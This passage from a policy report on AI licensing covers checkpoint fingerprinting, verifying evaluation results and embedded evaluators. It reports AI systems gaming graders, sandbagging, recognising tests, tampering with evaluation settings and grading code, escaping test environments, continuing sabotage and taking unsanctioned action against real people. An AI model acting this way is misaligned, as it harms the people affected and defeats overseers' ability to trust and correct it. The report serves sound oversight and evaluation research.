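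The exact figures are uncertain, because a single scenario changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points. At the peak, a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers. The fall is better supported than the rise, since the 95% confidence intervals at the peak (34–58%) and at the end (5–20%) don't overlap.

A low final rate also doesn't show whether the model lost the tendency or stopped expressing it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes this problem in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one test that tempts a model to falsify logs, a late checkpoint from before safety training reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9% of its answers, and the released model did so in 2.7%. The falsification rate fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons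 or learned not to mention the graders. In another test, where a high score would block the model's deployment, the rate of bad behaviour rose from 1.7% at the late checkpoint to 10.8% in the released model.

Smaller models provide examples of both loss and suppression. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that late in training, a 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost its mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a copying mechanism that caused errors early in training, until other parts of the model learned to suppress it. Someone who studied only the final model would largely miss that history.

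An evaluator can try to distinguish the two by fine-tuning the finished model. If a few examples bring the behaviour back, the model probably still had the ability. By contrast, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data were hard to teach the missing biology.

Checkpoints are also evidence of whether the run followed its plan. Apollo wants developers to record each time they changed course, such as by going back to an earlier checkpoint or adding a dataset, and what prompted the change. An authority could check that record against the checkpoints from before and after each change. A developer that repeatedly trains away alarming reasoning could end up teaching the model to reason less openly, even if each change is reasonable on its own.

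Apollo estimates a roughly 50% or greater chance that scheming would be detectable during post-training but much harder to find in the finished model. By scheming, it means a model covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The estimate is a judgement about something nobody has yet observed in a real model, and Apollo plans to offer such assessments itself. Still, the o3 results make it plausible that some warning signs fade before release.

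### Four levels of access

An evaluator's level of access limits what they can learn from a checkpoint. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. The table draws on that paper and adds possession of the file as a separate level.

| Access | What an evaluator can do | Main drawback |
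|---|---|---|
| Queries | Run tests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Can miss abilities that the prompts don't bring out; unreliable for finding backdoors |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further to bring out suppressed abilities | The examples and results could help someone misuse the model |
| Internal activations | Read the numbers inside the network while it works, and look for signs of deception or hidden skills | The evaluator may be able to reconstruct parts of the model |
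| Full weights | Do all of this without the developer watching, count the parameters and compute the fingerprint | A thief could run the model |

Charnock and colleagues list checkpoints under black-box access because an evaluator can query an earlier version of the model without seeing inside it. A licence would therefore have to specify which checkpoints the authority can examine and how deeply.

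Some questions about a model can't be answered just by querying it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned copies of o3's checkpoints on invented documents to find out whether it was following its developer's wishes or just trying to please its grader. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

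A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%, so the model had become much more sensitive to its grader during training. Both checkpoints predate safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that customers used.

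Apollo distinguishes two arrangements for queries. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the transcripts, or it can let the evaluator query the checkpoints directly and follow up on odd answers. The first is easier to arrange but produces declared evidence. If the developer committed to the checkpoint before receiving the questions, the authority could later repeat a random sample of the tests on the same file.

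### How large the files are

A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes if each weight is a 16-bit number. Resuming training or rerunning a segment also requires the optimiser's state. A common optimiser keeps two running averages for each weight, usually as 32-bit numbers, and many developers also save a 32-bit master copy of the weights.

| Contents | One checkpoint | 20 checkpoints | Time to send one at 100 gigabits per second |
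|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 terabytes | 40 terabytes | Under 3 minutes |
| Weights and running averages | 10 terabytes | 200 terabytes | 13 minutes |
| Weights, running averages and master copy | 14 terabytes | 280 terabytes | 19 minutes |

Keeping 20 full checkpoints would take about ten large hard disks, a trivial cost for a frontier developer. Keeping one for every hour of a 90-day run would take about 30 petabytes, so a licence should specify which ones to keep. Testing a checkpoint requires more equipment than storing it. Just loading the 16-bit weights would take at least 25 H100 GPUs, since each has 80 gigabytes of memory.

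These sizes also explain why developers worry about copies. The weights alone would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

### Filing fingerprints

The authority doesn't have to hold the checkpoints to make sure that they stay the same. MIRI proposes that developers commit to all checkpoints with at least one independent body without revealing them. This could work as follows:

1. When a checkpoint is due, the developer saves it and computes its fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long with a common method. Each server can process its own part of the file, and the developer then combines the results.
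2. The developer sends the authority the fingerprint, the training step and the compute used so far. The authority records the time and signs a receipt.
3. The developer stores the file.
4. If the authority later asks for that checkpoint, the developer produces it in a secure place.
5. The authority computes the fingerprint again. If it matches, the file is the one the developer committed to, and testing can begin.

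The fingerprint keeps the developer from substituting a different checkpoint later. Suppose evaluators learn in September that a model can help with cyberattacks, and the authority asks for the March checkpoint to see whether the developer should have noticed then. The developer can't retrain the March version to look harmless and pass it off as the original, because changing even one weight would change the fingerprint.

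A fixed schedule lets the authority easily notice a missing checkpoint. But the method can't reveal a checkpoint that the developer saved outside the schedule and never filed, such as one from a secret continuation of the run on another cluster. To find it, the authority would need the methods for detecting undeclared training.

A fingerprint also doesn't prove that the developer filed a genuine checkpoint. The developer might have trained a copy to fail dangerous-capability tests and then filed that copy. Re-execution from the previous checkpoint could expose this if the authority happened to choose that segment. A developer could also delete a checkpoint it didn't want inspected and blame a disk failure, so the licence could require two copies in different places and treat the loss of both as a breach.

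### Is the released model the tested one?

The same method can link a test result to a product. The evaluators record the fingerprint of the file they tested, and the authority compares it with that of the file the developer releases. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can make the comparison. If customers can reach the model only over the internet, an inspector has to compute the fingerprint on the servers, or a protected processor has to sign a statement of what it loaded. If the developer compresses the model for release, the evaluators should test the compressed version or repeat the compression.

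Models with identical weights can behave differently in use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two models have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Their weight files could have the same fingerprint even though the models would answer some requests differently. The developer would therefore also have to commit to the safeguards, the standing instructions and the software around the model.

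### When to test

An authority could require tests at fixed amounts of compute. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, a test after every 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would mean one every four and a half days. Fixed points keep the developer from choosing to test when the results would look favorable. The authority could also stop a run based on the results, much as a review board can stop a drug trial after seeing interim results.

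Thorough testing takes longer than four and a half days. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations. In those four weeks, this run would use another 31% of its compute. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The authority could run quick automated tests at every point, save the longer evaluations for two or three important ones, and order a pause if the early results were worrying. Apollo argues that testing during a run needn't delay the release, which is true unless the authority orders a pause.

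Post-training needs its own testing schedule. If checkpoints are tested every 5% of the run, fine-tuning as brief as that of Llama 3.1 405B could start and finish between two tests. Behaviour can also change quickly during post-training. In OLMo-3, the rate of power-seeking answers rose from 34% to 46% between steps 175 and 200, although some of that increase could be noise.

### Comparing results with predictions

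The authority could also ask the developer to file, before the run, the pretraining loss and test scores it expects at each checkpoint, with a range for each. The developer would then have to explain any result far outside its range. It may have used undeclared data, changed its methods, or misunderstood what its training would produce.

If the developer files 20 predictions, each with a 90% chance of being right, 18 should be right on average. If the predictions are independent, there is only about a 1% chance that fewer than 15 will be right. Results from the same run are not fully independent, so an authority shouldn't treat a count that low as proof of anything. It should also limit how wide the predicted ranges can be, because a developer that predicts a score between 0 and 100% will always be right.

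Loss is probably the easiest result to predict, but it gives little warning that a model is about to acquire a particular skill. Liu and colleagues note that loss falls smoothly even when a skill appears suddenly. They could reconstruct the learning curves of untested combined tasks from those of related tasks, explaining 68–84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. This method could help an authority that can run only a limited number of tests, but it fills in missing results from the same run and doesn't forecast later ones.

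*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* comes closer to providing an advance warning. It fixed its rules beforehand and looked for an internal pattern that should appear before a model can continue repeated random sequences. In one OLMo model, the pattern was present after 8 billion training tokens and the skill after 12 billion. In another, the pattern was present after 1 billion and the skill after 21 billion. An evaluator limited to queries could not have seen the pattern. However, this skill is very basic, and nobody seems to have found a similar early sign for hacking or weapons knowledge.

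### Models that never stop changing

Some models keep changing after release, so there is no final checkpoint to approve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks. AISI reported that the first version could not complete an attack on a network called "Cooling Tower", while a newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an attack on a second network in 6 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the earlier version succeeded on that second network in 3 of 10 attempts and that the newer one also went to Anthropic's partners. Ten attempts are few, but an approval for "Mythos Preview" could have covered two models with different abilities.

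A licence could require the developer to file a fingerprint for every set of weights it puts into use, including inside the company, and to run the quick tests on each. A full evaluation would follow when a score moved by more than an agreed amount, or when the extra training since the last evaluation reached a set limit. That limit would have to be low, because the small model in the JRC study gained a lot from a little extra training.

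The same problem can arise before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer apply to the version that customers get.

### Does inspection make theft easier?

Every copy of the weights is another thing to steal, and a checkpoint from before safety training may be especially useful to a criminal because it refuses fewer requests. Evaluators can also learn secrets without taking a file, because the probabilities a model gives for each possible next word can reveal parts of its architecture.

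Apollo separates secrets that are valuable only in bulk from those that fit in a few sentences. A limit on outgoing data protects bulk secrets well. If evaluators could take out 1 gigabyte of test results a day, they would need more than five years to remove a 2-terabyte model. The limit can't stop someone from remembering how a training method works, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements for that. For early trials, Apollo suggests using older runs, whose secrets have lost much of their value.

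Inspection at the developer's site avoids creating another copy of the weights. Evaluators work on the developer's machines, with temporary accounts and access only to what they need. But the authority also has information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the general problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The Commission's power under Regulation 2026/1755 to have logging disabled would matter even more during a run, when the next checkpoint may be only days away. The authority would also need its own device to check the fingerprint, since the developer could load a different model.

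A protected processor could test a checkpoint without the developer seeing the tests or the authority seeing the weights. The developer would send it an encrypted checkpoint, the authority would send encrypted tests, and the processor would release only the results they had agreed on. Petrie and colleagues propose future chips that could let weights leave a protected device only in encrypted form, readable only by other approved devices. The chips could also require tests at regular points and stop training if a score was too high. Petrie and colleagues caution that developers might train models to underperform on such tests, and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem. Charnock and colleagues add that existing privacy tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large computations.

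Under joint custody, the authority would hold an encrypted copy of each checkpoint, and the authority and the developer would each hold part of the key, so that neither could open the copy alone. A thief who took the authority's disks couldn't read the checkpoints, and the developer couldn't destroy the evidence by deleting its own copy. The developer could still refuse to supply its part of the key, so a court could hold a third part, with any two of the three enough to open the copy. The authority should also open a few copies at random, because it can't otherwise tell whether they contain real checkpoints. MIRI's design, written for hostile states, doesn't allow confidential data to leave the site even when encrypted, so under that design the copies would have to stay in a jointly locked store at the data centre.

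The model itself can be a security problem. During external testing, Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but an authority that tested unreleased checkpoints would need to isolate them more strictly than ordinary software.

For a domestic licence, inspection at the developer's site seems the best starting point, because it needs no new hardware and leaves the weights where they are. It still needs agreed security rules. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) found that AI, unlike nuclear energy, has no universally recognised standards for secure outside assessments.

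### Who has received checkpoints

The clearest known case of checkpoint access is the o3 study by Højmark and colleagues, a joint project of Apollo and OpenAI. The researchers could fine-tune checkpoints from different points in the run, which is deeper access than most outside evaluators get. But Apollo took part as OpenAI's research partner, and the study's results could not have stopped the run.

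*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests that AISI ran for a government on pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, as part of an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic. AISI found no unprompted sabotage in either model. When it started the models partway through a sabotage attempt, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. A pre-release snapshot can come from very late in training, so testing one isn't the same as following a run from the beginning.

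Anthropic gives outside evaluators different versions of a model, for example with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Most published results, however, describe the model at the end of training. The system card for Mythos 5.1 reports results for the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise.

The evaluation organisation METR has received other kinds of inside information. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR thanks the four companies in the report for more direct access to non-public information than in earlier outside evaluations.

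No government appears to have received a regular series of checkpoints from a frontier run in progress. Evaluators' existing access depends on the developer's consent. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was reportedly the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The British government replied that AISI continued to work with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

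## Checking the evaluation results

A regulator that can test a checkpoint, or read about someone else's tests of it, still has to decide how much the results show. For example, a model that fails a hacking test gets the same score whether it lacks the skill, refuses to try because its safeguards are on, uses up its computing budget halfway, or needs a program that the testers forgot to install.

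### What has to come with a score

Before a score counts as evidence, the authority needs to know at least the following:

- The version of the model. AISI got different results from two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, so the record should include the fingerprint of the weights as well as the name.
- The safeguards. With refusals and filters switched on, a test measures what customers can get out of the model. With them off, it measures what someone could do after bypassing them or stealing the weights.
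- The tools, prompts and starting position. A model that starts with a staff password has an easier task than one that starts outside the network.
- The computing allowed per attempt, usually given in tokens. A model that fails with 2 million tokens may succeed with 50 million.
- The number of attempts, and how the tester combined them.
- The grader, which may be a program, a person or another AI model, and may work for the developer.

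Testers summarize repeated attempts at a task in different ways, which are easy to confuse. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluation company Irregular, gives an average success rate of 59% on one set of hacking tasks. On another set, it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 tasks "at least once". The second kind of figure can be high even when most attempts fail. A model that succeeds on only 10% of its attempts at a task has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

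The count also has to include attempts the developer would rather not report. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 3% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. A developer that wanted a low score could repeat the ten-attempt test 25 times, and would have a 51% chance of getting at least one test with no successes to show the authority. Registering each test before it starts would prevent this.

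Governments are trying to agree on rules for such reports. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group made up of the EU and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. In its account of the network's agreed practices, AISI asks evaluators to report enough for others to replicate the result, explain whether they were testing the model at its best or in ordinary use, and check the transcripts for faults.

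ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, adds the questions of whether the test measures what the evaluators claim and whether its conditions resemble those in which people will use the model. A computer security quiz could fail on the first count, since a model that knows the answers may not be able to break into a network.

A broken test that nobody can solve makes every model look safe. The UK government's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* therefore requires evidence that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one sample of the test. The test's designers must also run it on a frontier model and check the logs for faulty tools and connection errors. A licensing authority could demand the same evidence for every test a developer relies on.

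### Reading, repeating and testing afresh

An authority can read the developer's report, re-run the developer's test, or run a test of its own.

Reading the evaluation results takes the least effort. A reader can notice a missing token limit and, with the full transcripts, see whether the model refused or a tool crashed. But the score is still declared evidence, and the developer chose which test to report.

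To re-run a test, the authority needs the tasks, the prompts, the settings and access to the same version of the model. It can then observe the score directly, though the result may not match the developer's exactly. If a model succeeds 45% of the time and the developer and the authority each make ten attempts, their counts will differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. If the developer reports 3 successes and the authority gets 6, the difference is therefore only weak evidence of cheating. Re-running a test also reproduces any flaws in its design, so if the developer left out the dangerous part of a task, the authority will get a similarly reassuring score.

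If the authority builds its own test, it can choose what to measure and keep the tasks secret, so the developer can't train the model on them. But the test takes time to build, and the authority needs people who can get a model to perform at its best when they have only just started working with it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify each of the developer's specific safety claims. This would suit a licence because the authority could write those claims into the conditions. It could then re-run a random sample of the developer's tests and run its own tests only for the few results that decide whether the training run may continue.

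### Who tests frontier models now

In the United States, the testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that these bring the total to five developers, after earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

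By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The agreements are voluntary, and NIST announced no minimum testing time or duty to publish results.

The British institute, AISI, also depends on developers' consent, but it publishes much more. Founded in 2023, it studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. It has worked with CAISI since 2024, when the two tested OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

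METR examines both what AI models can do and how companies control them, as it did in its report on internal agents at four developers. It also investigates incidents. In August 2026, it reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored their evaluation. An inspector who had only tested the finished model from outside would have had little chance of discovering this.

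In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier companies promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would cover how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents may do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals the developer intended.

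OpenAI started first, on a smaller scale. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which researches how AI models behave) and Goodfire (which studies the internals of neural networks). OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure site, employee interviews, a way to settle disputes, and disclosure periods around publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months examining training, internal use and evaluations for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo also obtained the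 right to explain publicly what limited its work, so if it finds no such attempts, readers should be able to tell whether a restricted search could be the reason.

| Arrangement | What testers receive | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and five developers | Models before release, often with reduced or no safeguards | No minimum announced | No duty announced |
| AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra | A version from before release, with cyber safeguards off | Four days | Results and a technical report |
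| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment evaluations, on site | Six weeks | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits | Four months, six people | Public reports, including on the limits of the work |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but praises the choice of partners and points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

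A second worry is whether evaluators are independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should have full editorial control and that no developer should own them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replies that the forum's twelve members are closely connected. Some share board members, and much of their money comes from the effective altruism movement, which funds a lot of work on AI risk. The head of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI.

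These ties probably bias evaluators in opposite directions. An evaluator might be lenient because of a former employer, or alarmist because of a funder worried about extinction. The letter asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate such conflicts of interest but doesn't prohibit them. An authority could reduce the problem by choosing and paying the evaluators itself, and by using several with different backers.

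The EU is working on both issues. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July workshop where the AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to another workshop, in January 2027, on embedded evaluations. It lists what evaluators might see, including training data, deployment logs and advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how long evaluators should stay and on what grounds a developer could delay or redact their findings. These ideas are still under discussion and are not yet law, unlike the Commission's power under Article 92 to evaluate a model.

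### The test of GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results that come with most of the necessary conditions. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models had to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help. AISI had planted a weak route into its earlier networks, but not into this one. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's design underwent threat modelling and a security review. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

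| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |

The widely quoted time of 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of $50, was GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence, because if the true success rate were below 78%, that result would happen less than 5% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI left out a twelfth run that was cut short by an unrelated infrastructure fault. That seems reasonable, and counting the run as a failure would still give a success rate of 92%. But testers need a rule for such cases before they start, or they could discard any run they disliked.

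Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out what limits the result:

- Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watching and responding. The test therefore can't show whether the model would escape detection or keep its access on a live network.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively began as if an attacker already had a foothold.
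- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. That meant fewer ways in, but also less to search through.
- The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have.
- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result doesn't describe what an ordinary customer can do.

The setup error mainly affects how an authority could use the result. The test supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it, but not that it can gain that foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests that start with and without a foothold.

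Whether the result would breach a licence depends on the wording of the condition. OpenAI places a model in its highest cyber risk category, "Critical", if it can devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI considers its results to support this rating, so a condition modelled on OpenAI's definition would apply to GPT-6.2 Astra. Checking a condition about the danger of the public version would require another test with the safeguards on.

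AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its system card on 17 November. Twelve runs at the median time add up to about 185 hours, so AISI must have carried out several at once to finish in four days. At the median cost, the twelve runs came to about $2,000. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. An authority planning its budget should expect to spend far more on building tests than on running them.

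### Too little effort

Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do, with better prompts, suitable tools, more computing power or extra training. Testers who stop too early will score the model too low, and a developer that faces stricter rules above a certain score has a reason to stop early.

Computing limits can have a large effect on evaluation results. AISI measures hacking ability by the length of task, in human experts' time, that a model can complete reliably. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI later showed that raising such limits changes both the measured ability and how fast it appears to grow. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, in its tests of Mythos Preview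 on an earlier network, "The Last Ones".

Testers can also learn more from the same attempts by recording partial progress. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI reports that it got through an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but averaged 16 steps. If testers had counted only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that couldn't complete the first step.

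A licensing authority could require testers to keep raising the token limit until the score levels off, and to report the score at each limit. It could also require the developer to hand over the prompts and tools that its own staff use to get the best results. Outside testers would otherwise spend much of a short test period rediscovering them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Apollo names this as one of the main weaknesses of testing only the final checkpoint. The checkpoint studies found that OpenAI's o3 reasoned about its graders. When it did, its good behaviour in a test was poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. A model could also deliberately underperform on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging.

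It is difficult to hide a test from the model being tested. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred its human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A frontier model that can do original security research will presumably notice at least as much.

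Evaluators with deeper access can look for hidden skills by fine-tuning the model or comparing it with earlier checkpoints. They can also copy real work into the test, so the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. None of these methods is reliable enough for an authority to rule out hidden skills.

A model that knows it is being tested can pretend to be unable to break into a network, but it can't fake a successful break-in if the network and the grading are sound. Test awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a low score on a dangerous skill, or a record of good behaviour, but not a high score.

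### Tampering with the test

The grading is not always reliable. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model asked to recover a secret file from a server might, for example, find the expected answer in the testing software instead. That would raise its score without showing the skill the test was meant to measure, although it may well show a different skill.

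Models can tamper with evaluations as well as find shortcuts in them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

An authority can make tampering harder by keeping the grader and the answers on a separate machine that the model can't reach, and by recording the settings before and after each run. It should also read the transcripts of successful attempts as well as failed ones. If a model solved 20 of 100 tasks and reviewers found that it had cheated on 8 of them, the report should give both figures. Reading every transcript by hand is impractical because one attempt can run to millions of tokens. AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps evaluators find the parts that need a closer look.

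An authority that took on testing would also take on the risk that the models cause harm outside the test. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which is an attack on a target through software the target relies on. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made since, and the work that remained.

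Developers can also spoil a test by training the model on the questions. The authority can check for this by writing new variants of a published test. If the model does much worse on the variants, it was probably trained on the originals.

### Proving which test ran on which model

When the developer runs the test on its own machines, the authority needs some assurance that the stated model took the stated test. A protected processor, like those that can sign records of training, could provide it:

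1. The developer commits to the weights, the safeguards and the surrounding software. The authority commits to the tasks, prompts, token limit and grading program.
2. The processor loads both sets of files and checks that their fingerprints match the commitments.
3. It runs the test and saves the transcripts.
4. It signs a statement that contains the fingerprints, the settings, the number of attempts and the score.
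5. The authority checks the signature, and can later compare the fingerprint of the weights with that of the released model.

Each statement should also carry a serial number. Otherwise the developer could run the test 25 times and submit only the most convenient result.

The extra cost looks small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* puts the slowdown at under 7% for using a finished model, which is what a test involves. At 7%, the median attempt on Zero Energy would cost about $12 more. Covering everything outside the processor is harder. In a hacking test, the model sends commands to a whole simulated network, and the statement proves little about the result unless it also covers those machines. The authority also has to trust the chipmaker and guard against tampering with the hardware.

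A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip but would cost much more. At the speed of the zkLLM system with a 7-billion-parameter model, proving 1,000 exam questions of 2,048 tokens each would take about 13 hours, which an authority could accept. Proving one hacking attempt of 100 million tokens would take at least 27 days, even for such a small model. If the cost of an attempt on Zero Energy rose 249-fold, in line with zkLLM's slowdown, it would go from $168 to about $42,000, and twelve attempts would cost about $500,000.

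The authority can check the results more cheaply by re-running a random sample of the questions, provided that the model's output is exactly repeatable. If a developer had falsified 5% of its answers, re-running 60 randomly chosen questions would reveal at least one false answer with 95% probability. As with training records, the developer would have to commit to all its answers before the authority drew the sample.

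All of these methods verify the record of a test. A model that sandbagged would get a perfectly valid signature on its low score.

### Why a failed test proves less

One genuine success shows that a model has an ability, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure is much harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but AISI notes that it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI calls the results of the two newer models "a floor, not a ceiling".

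Part of the uncertainty is statistical. If a model fails all 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. If the rate is 5%, the model has a 54% chance of failing 12 times in a row, yet an attacker who tries 100 times is almost certain to succeed. At $168 each, 100 attempts would cost less than $17,000.

The authority can reduce this part of the uncertainty by paying for more attempts. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299 attempts that all fail, which would cost about $50,000 at the same price. But those attempts would cover only one network, one set of tools and one way of prompting. They can't rule out success with a method that nobody tried, or show that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

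Developers also find it difficult to rule out dangerous abilities. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level, and strengthened its safeguards as if it had. A licence could require developers to take the precautions that a dangerous ability would call for unless they can give good reasons to think the ability is absent.

Easier tests can supply some of those reasons. An attack like "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and a model that got each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the attack in 19% of its attempts. At 80% per step, it would complete fewer than one in a thousand. A model that often fails at single steps, even with generous help, is therefore very unlikely to manage the whole attack. Failures at single steps are better evidence than a dozen failures at the full task, though we still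 need to know that the model tried.

Such evidence also goes out of date even when the weights stay the same, because people find better prompts and build better tools. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for a lot longer than it did. An authority that accepts a failed test as grounds for approval should set an expiry date for the result and then repeat the test with the best methods available.

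## How drug regulators monitor clinical trials, and what carries over

Drug regulators have decades of experience judging a product from tests that its maker ran. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States pays for the clinical trials, recruits the doctors who conduct them and reports the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the medicine may go on sale. Supporters of AI licensing often cite this system as an example to follow. Some of its practices are worth copying, but the FDA directly observes much less of a trial than its reputation suggests.

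### From application to approval

A drug trial goes through roughly these steps, most of which HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007) describes in detail:

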